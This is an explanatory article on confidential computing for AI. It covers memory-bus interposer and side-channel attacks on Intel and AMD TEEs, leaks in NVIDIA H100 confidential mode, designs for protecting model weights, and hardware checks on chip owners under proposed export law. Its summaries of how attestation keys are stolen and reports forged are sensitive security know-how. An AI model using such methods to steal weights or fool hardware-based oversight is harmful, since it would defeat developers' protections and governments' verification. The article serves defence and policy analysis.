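Battering RAM was possible because the memory encryption doesn't check freshness, meaning whether data is the latest version written. The attack uses an interposer that costs about $50 and behaves normally while the server starts. The attacker later flips a switch, and the device redirects protected addresses to locations the attacker controls. The attacker can then corrupt the encrypted contents or replace them with older ones. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the attack works against SGX and SEV-SNP on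 servers with DDR4 memory. The newer DDR5 standard blocks it by sending addresses in a different format.

In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) exploit the same gap on DDR5 in another way. Their interposer, built from $159 of parts, makes the memory module discard a write without the CPU detecting it. The old contents stay in place and still decrypt correctly, so the CPU accepts them as current. An attacker needs a few minutes of physical access to the server to install the interposer and can do everything else through the host software.

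On TDX, the researchers used dropped writes to corrupt the tables that determine which physical memory a CVM can reach. In TDX's default mode, this let them switch a victim's CVM into debug mode, copy its memory in plaintext and restore the original data, leaving the victim no sign of tampering. Each attempt to enable debug mode had a 50 percent chance of success. TDX's optional mode prevents tampering with another customer's CVM, but an attacker could still give a malicious CVM the attestation measurement of a trusted one. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) describes DDRop as the first interposer attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system.

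WireTap and TEE.fail only observe memory traffic. They exploit the weakness in the table's last column, which is that writing the same value to the same address twice produces the same ciphertext. An observer who knows which values a program is likely to use can build a dictionary that matches ciphertexts to values. WireTap did this on DDR4, and TEE.fail extended it to DDR5 in October 2025 with second-hand equipment costing under $1,000. Earlier work had put the price of such a setup at around $170,000.

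Chuang and colleagues recovered the key that certifies a fully patched Intel server's attestation reports. They observed the server signing a single message and worked out the key from the values that the calculation looked up. With the key, they could sign a report claiming that any software was running under TDX or SGX, even on a computer with no protection.

TEE.fail undermines the protection of GPU workloads without attacking the GPU itself. A customer relies on the CPU's attestation report to know that the GPU is working for the right confidential virtual machine. Chuang and colleagues forged the CPU's report and presented it with a genuine NVIDIA report from another computer. Two applications built on Phala Network's dstack, including a front end for a language model, passed NVIDIA's checks while running with no TEE protection.

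The same team extracted signing keys from a cryptographic library inside a CVM on AMD's latest generation of server CPUs. Ciphertext hiding did not prevent the attack because it stops only host software, not a probe on the bus, from reading the ciphertext.

### How far one stolen key spreads

Each Intel server has its own attestation key, so stealing one does not directly expose the others. But as Keysight (2025) explains, a customer cannot tell an attestation report signed by the real CPU from one signed with a stolen copy of its key. The thief can use that copy from anywhere, on any number of machines, to impersonate a trusted server.

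An attack does the most damage when many servers share a secret. The blockchain system Secret Network gave every validating machine the same master key, so Chuang and colleagues obtained the key for the whole network by attacking a single machine. An AI service that releases one decryption key to every server in its fleet takes a similar risk.

Intel can revoke the certificate for a stolen key, after which any verifier that checks for revocation will reject reports signed with it. But someone has to discover the theft first, and forged reports look the same as real ones. Revocation also cannot take back weights or prompts that customers have already handed over. Manufacturers can fix a software flaw with an update, and customers can refuse machines that don't have it. Intel told the researchers that microcode cannot change how the memory encryption works, so existing CPUs cannot be patched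 against interposer attacks. An attacker whose stolen key is revoked can therefore buy another server and extract a new one.

Some blockchain projects have therefore started to check where a CPU is. They accept only servers verified to be in a known cloud, or CPUs on a list of machines in secure locations. This limits who can use a stolen key, but it again requires some of the trust in the operator that attestation was supposed to replace.

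An attacker may also divert a customer's data after a successful attestation check. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports on research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden into connections that combine attestation with TLS. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation evidence to the connection. None reliably ensured that the data went to the server the customer had verified, and a compromised machine could take that server's place. The problem affects Contrast, from the German company Edgeless Systems, and Meta's Private Processing.

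### Weak points in the GPU

Gu and colleagues tested six paths that carry data between the CVM and an H100. They found that encryption protects most of the bulk data and commands, but some of the information used to coordinate transfers is exposed to the host.

The clearest leak was in the path for driver commands. The GPU and CVM encrypt the contents of each command but leave most of its metadata in plaintext. A host can follow the progress of commands and may be able to reorder, repeat or drop them by altering the markers that show which command comes next. When the driver clears GPU memory for reuse, the host can read the clearing commands and tamper with the signal that the job is done. A false signal might indicate that the GPU has erased data when it has not, although the researchers did not demonstrate such an attack.

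A third path manages memory shared between CPU and GPU. Part of its command queue is unprotected, so a host might point the GPU toward malicious commands, but the GPU's signature check may stop them from running. The remaining findings are less serious. The time a memory transfer takes reveals something about its size, and the host can see when the GPU records a memory fault.

The sixth path is CUDA, NVIDIA's software platform for running programs on its GPUs. It is the most important of the six because it carries the user's data, the model weights and the program code, but the researchers could not assess it because NVIDIA keeps the relevant software closed. Outsiders also cannot tell whether any of the 1,042 locations still readable in the register scan exposes something useful. Gu and colleagues reported their findings to NVIDIA and recommend encrypting the bookkeeping and disguising differences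 in timing.

Rowhammer attacks flip bits in memory by repeatedly accessing neighboring rows. They have worked on NVIDIA workstation cards with GDDR6 memory, but this does not show that they would work on the H100 or B200, which use a different type of memory (HBM) with error correction.

### What Intel and AMD exclude

Intel and AMD both consider interposer attacks out of scope for their products. Intel (2025) repeated this position after TEE.fail, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigation. But when researchers found that someone with physical access might run their own code on the PSP, AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* offered a fix even though it called that flaw out of scope too. A firmware update could address that flaw, while protecting memory against interposers would probably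 require new hardware.

Excluding physical attacks is hard to reconcile with the usual promise that customers need not trust their cloud provider, because the provider owns the building and employs the technicians. De Meulemeester and colleagues add that someone could plant an interposer during shipping, or that a government could compel access. Confidential computing can still protect customers from the provider's remote administrators, but customers have to trust the provider's physical security. That may be reasonable for a large cloud company with guarded data centers and a reputation to protect, but it is much less reasonable for a blockchain network that lets anyone join with a server at home.

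The NVIDIA white paper claims more protection against interposers than the CPU can provide. The claim is supported on the bus to the GPU, where traffic is encrypted with integrity and freshness protection. But the plaintext also passes through the confidential virtual machine (CVM), whose memory has much weaker protection.

Excluding side channels is more awkward because many need no physical access. TDXRay requires only control of the host software, which is what customers buy confidential computing to guard against. Intel excludes side channels of this type from its threat model. After AMD reviewed the research for its own CPUs, its *TDXRay* (2026) called the techniques known and out of scope and advised developers to avoid memory accesses that depend on secret data. An ordinary tokenizer makes such accesses for every word of a prompt. One of the technology's main selling points is that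 customers can move an existing AI service into a CVM without changing its code, but a service moved this way is still exposed to the leak.

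## What could it do for model-weight security and AI governance?

A thief who copies a frontier model's weights can run the model without its developer's safeguards, and the developer cannot take the copy back. Confidential computing can reduce the number of people and programs that can copy the weights. Some governments and researchers also want to use this kind of hardware to check how the owners of AI chips use them. For that purpose, the hardware must be secure against the owners themselves, who have physical access to the chips.

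### A design for protecting weights

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by the security company Pattern Labs (now Irregular) and Anthropic, describes how to serve a model so that its weights are in plaintext only inside a TEE. The design assumes that the attacker controls everything outside the TEE.

A small loader program in the TEE obtains the decryption key through key release and runs the model. The loader contains no secrets, so the developer, the cloud provider and the customers can all read its source code. Whoever compiles the code could still add something that isn't in the source. A reproducible build addresses this by having each party compile the source separately and check that the results are identical.

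Much depends on where the key-management service runs:

| Location of the service | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The cloud provider's own service | Easiest to set up | The provider, or an intruder in the developer's administrator account, can change the policy and decrypt the weights |
| A machine the developer runs | The cloud provider cannot edit the policy | The developer must secure the service and check attestation correctly, and requests cross an outside network |
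| Inside the TEE | The key never leaves the TEE | Some TEEs have no permanent storage, so the service must run without interruption |

For especially dangerous models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the service offline except when a server needs to load the weights.

They separate flaws in the components, such as a CPU bug or a server altered during delivery, from mistakes in the system built on them. One easy mistake is to fix a security hole in the loader but leave the old version on the key-release policy's approved list. An attacker can then start the old loader, pass attestation, receive the key and exploit the hole. Encrypted weights are still worth stealing, because a thief can store them until the key leaks or someone breaks the encryption.

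The design covers only inference. An unencrypted backup, or a copy left on the training servers, would defeat it.

### RAND's security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), from the research institute RAND, defines five levels of protection. They run from SL1, meant to stop amateurs, to SL5, meant to withstand the most capable states. As Pattern Labs and Anthropic summarize it, RAND strongly recommends confidential computing, where available, for models that need SL4 or SL5. It sets three conditions:

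- The TEE must resist physical attack.
- The key that encrypts the weights must originate and stay inside the TEE.
- Auditors must have checked the code in the TEE, and someone must have signed it.

The two documents are not fully independent, since Irregular notes that its chief executive, Dan Lahav, co-wrote the RAND report.

TEE.fail and DDRop showed that current server CPUs do not meet the first condition on their own. A developer aiming for SL4 therefore has to add guards, locked cages and tamper detection, and control who services the machines. The second condition rules out the cloud provider's key service, which is the easiest option in the table.

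For SL5, RAND also recommends a team that searches for unknown flaws in every component protecting the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic discuss going further for SL4 and SL5 models by keeping the weights out of the developer's own reach from the start of training. A developer could train on hardened ordinary servers and destroy the unencrypted copies afterward, or it could train inside a TEE. Training inside a TEE takes roughly 10 to 13 percent longer on eight B200s. It would also prevent researchers from opening a model's files and examining them directly.

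### Confidential Bare Metal

A developer that rents a virtual machine runs it on the cloud provider's hypervisor, and several of the attacks on AMD's CPUs started from the hypervisor. NVIDIA's Confidential Bare Metal is for developers that rent whole servers. NVIDIA says AI labs "operate and verify the environment themselves," which keeps the infrastructure provider outside the trusted boundary.

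NVIDIA launched its bare-metal option for confidential computing on October 21, 2026, according to Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026). Supported machines include the Grace Blackwell NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs, and eight-GPU Rubin servers. Google Cloud is adding support on its GB300 systems, and Cohere plans to use the option in Model Vault.

Removing the provider's hypervisor denies attackers one powerful position, but the provider's technicians can still reach the servers. NVIDIA's short description gives no threat model for this arrangement, so a developer has no basis to assume it resists an interposer.

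### What stays exposed

Flawed code inside the TEE still puts the weights at risk, because an attacker who takes over the inference server can read whatever the server can. A developer can reduce this risk by keeping the loader small and limiting where it can send data.

People with authority over the system are also a risk. An employee who controls the build could add code that leaks the weights, and attestation would still pass if the modified program were on the approved list. NVIDIA lists a compromised attestation or key-release administrator among the threats it does not cover. Requiring two people to approve each change to the build or the policy would help, but the organization would have to enforce that rule because the chip cannot.

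Protection also varies between chips. Jang's *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* reported that Google's TPUs did not support confidential computing on the accelerator as of late 2025. By then, Anthropic had become the first frontier lab with partnerships at Amazon, Google and Microsoft. If a developer runs one model on several kinds of chip, its weights are only as secure as they are on the least protected chip.

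Anthropic's use of outside clouds led to a dispute over whether it was meeting its security standard. Under the ASL-3 standard as worded in 2025, Anthropic promised protection against corporate espionage teams but not against sophisticated insiders, meaning people who have or can obtain access to systems that process the weights. In November 2025, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argued there that Anthropic was probably breaking this promise. Amazon, Google and Microsoft host Claude's weights, and he thought a determined team inside one of those companies could take them. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's chief information security officer, replied that the company applies ASL-3 protections in every environment, including the clouds, and has made no exceptions.

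The disagreement is about whether a cloud provider's engineer counts as an outside spy, whom the standard covers, or an insider, whom it may not. Habryka's reading fits the ordinary meaning of corporate espionage better, because these engineers work for another company. But whether Anthropic met the standard depends on controls at the cloud providers that outsiders cannot inspect. With confidential computing, Anthropic could publish which attested software receives its keys. That would give evidence about what remote administrators can access, but little about what technicians in the data center can.

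### Proposals for checking the chips' owner

Proposals for governing AI through its hardware differ in what they would check and in how much they would change the chips.

Attested training reports would show what a group of chips has computed. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally record a fingerprint of the weights in their memory while the owner keeps a log of each training run. An inspector would later examine a sample of chips and recompute parts of the logged runs to check whether the fingerprints match. If the owner had hidden a run, its fingerprints would not match any declared log.

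Location verification would show only where a chip is. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs and returns. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a reply that arrives after one millisecond came from at most about 100 kilometers away. The owner can delay the reply, which makes the chip seem farther away, but cannot make the signal travel faster. The Center for AI Safety, which campaigns for such checks, puts the accuracy at about 50 miles and says a software update would be enough. The method fails if someone extracts the chip's signing key, because a computer in an approved country could then sign replies on behalf of a chip elsewhere.

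*Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (Kulp et al., RAND, 2024) examines offline licensing, in which a chip runs at full capacity only while it holds a valid license signed by a regulator or the manufacturer. The license might cover a fixed amount of computing, after which the chip slows down or stops, so a smuggled chip would eventually become useless even if no one found it.

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG) are the most ambitious proposal. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) would put a second processor beside each AI chip to monitor the chip's instructions and data and block work that breaks an agreed rule. A sealed enclosure would protect both, and would erase their secrets or disable them if someone tried to open it. The design would be open source so that rival governments could inspect it, and software updates could change its rules. FlexHEG is a research proposal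 and would need new hardware, whereas confidential computing already ships in NVIDIA's data-center GPUs.

### Could a signed report rule out a large training run?

Suppose a company owns 10,000 H100s and must show that it has not trained a model with 10^26 operations, the threshold that California's SB 53 uses to define a frontier model. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers, and large training runs might achieve 40 percent of that. At that rate, the fleet would perform 4 × 10^18 operations per second and take about 290 days to reach the threshold.

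The simplest evidence would be running time. An H100 is about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, so the fleet would need 58 days at full speed. If signed records show that the chips ran for less than 58 days in total, the company could not have completed the run on them, whatever software it used.

A company that serves customers all year will exceed that limit, however, and inference can use as many operations as training. Its reports would have to show what kind of work the chips did:

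| What the report must contain | What it rules out | Available on the H100? |
|---|---|---|
| Identity of the chip and its firmware, with a signature | An imitation chip or altered firmware | Yes |
| The verifier's nonce and a counter that survives restarts | Old reports and unreported periods | Nonce only |
| Number of operations since the last report | More work than the company declared | No, and CC mode turns off the performance counters |
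| Which other chips it exchanged data with | A large run disguised as many small jobs | No |
| Fingerprints of the program, and of the weights before and after | Training disguised as inference, or a run split into stages | The program only, through the CPU's report |

The record of data exchange could be especially informative. If no chip ever worked with more than 63 others, each group of 64 would need about 124 years to reach 10^26 operations. But groups can train separately and occasionally combine their results over an ordinary network, so the record would have to include data that leaves through the CPU.

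With current hardware, the company could run every job in a CVM whose approved software logs the work and signs the log. This could show convincingly what happened inside the CVM, but not that nothing happened outside it, because the company could restart the GPUs with CC mode off, train a model and then return to the approved software.

Chips that never report are a bigger problem, because a verifier can't learn about them from other chips' reports, however accurate those are. The verifier therefore needs a register of who bought every chip, and has to treat missing reports as a reason for inspection. How many missing reports it can accept depends on the number of chips involved. At the same 40 percent utilization, 1,000 unreported H100s would need nearly eight years to complete the run, while 100,000 would need 29 days. Finishing within a year would take about 7,900. Losing track of 1 percent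 of a 10,000-chip fleet therefore hardly matters, but 1 percent of a million chips would be enough to complete the run in under a year.

Some of those chips are already missing from every register. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes vendors openly selling export-controlled H100s at a market in Shenzhen.

### The Chip Security Act

The main US bill in this area, the Chip Security Act, addresses smuggling rather than training. Lawmakers introduced it in May 2025, and early drafts focused on location. Amendment text on the House Rules Committee's (2025) website would have required exported chips to have a mechanism that "permits location verification." The looser version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 would let the Commerce Department choose among several mechanisms, including location pings and periodic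 inspections, according to Rehman's (2026) *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. The department would have up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that owners could move smuggled chips before a scheduled inspection, and notes that nuclear inspectors avoid this by coming unannounced.

The bill was not yet law in early December 2026. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported that senators would add it and two other chip measures to the annual defense bill (NDAA). Rehman wrote in November that negotiations were continuing and the final text should appear in December. On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott signaled support for a group of chip bills in the defense package, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

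NVIDIA has objected most strongly to controls that could disable a chip. In an August 2025 company blog post, its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that a kill switch or backdoor would give hackers and hostile states a weakness to exploit. This is a serious objection to licensing, because anyone who stole the licensing key could unlock restricted chips, and anyone who blocked renewals could shut down data centers. It is a much weaker objection to location checks. The Center for AI Safety points out that the bill says it must not be read as requiring a kill switch or geofencing (stopping a chip from working outside an approved area).

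The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, has a different objection, calling the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says NVIDIA's representatives told him privately that the company could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to requests for comment.

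NVIDIA's actions support Foster's account. On November 30, 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require neoclouds (companies that mainly rent out GPUs) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for government audits, and it already covers more than 100,000 data-center GPUs. Three days after the announcement, chief executive Jensen Huang told senators he believed smugglers were moving computers with NVIDIA chips into China, as Mollman (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*. In 2025 he had said there was no evidence of diversion. The technical case against location checks now looks weak, though NVIDIA can still reasonably argue about who should run them and what else they might collect.

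### Can attestation bind an owner?

The best argument for building on confidential computing is that companies are already buying chips that contain the signing keys and measured firmware. Attestation could also let a company prove facts about a training run without giving an inspector its weights or data, which matters if the inspector works for a rival government.

But these chips are designed to protect a tenant from a host, and an owner has far more opportunity to attack them than a cloud technician does. An owner can take servers to a laboratory, destroy several while learning how they work, and spend years on the problem. TEE.fail extracted an Intel attestation key, and an owner that did the same could forge the CPU's half of a training report. Nobody has published a comparable extraction from an H100. Since each GPU has its own key, forging reports for 10,000 of them would be laborious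 unless the owner found a firmware flaw that affected them all. Hardware reports are therefore more useful alongside inspections, sales records and measurements of power use than as a substitute for them.

The verifier also has to trust NVIDIA, since the company, or a government able to compel it, could approve firmware that produces false reports. A US regulator might accept that risk, but China probably would not. Its internet regulator summoned NVIDIA in July 2025 over suspected backdoors in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. FlexHEG's open design is meant to solve this problem, but inspectors would still need a way to confirm that the finished chips match the published plans.

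Confidentiality can also make oversight harder. Some governance proposals rely on cloud providers to notice dangerous training runs or misuse, and NVIDIA says it is applying new Commerce Department rules on remote access to chips worldwide. A provider whose customers use CVMs can still see who is paying, how many GPUs they rent and for how long, how much power the servers draw, and roughly how much data moves. It will notice a customer that rents 10,000 H100s for 290 days, but it cannot tell whether that customer is training a new model or serving an old one, or whether the weights are stolen.

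Providers could require large customers to run approved software that reports the type of job without revealing its contents. This would be harder with Confidential Bare Metal, where the customer controls all the software on the server. The provider would have to write the requirement into the contract and refuse to connect machines that fail attestation. Smaller-scale misuse would still be difficult to detect, because someone running a stolen model on eight GPUs looks much like any other customer.
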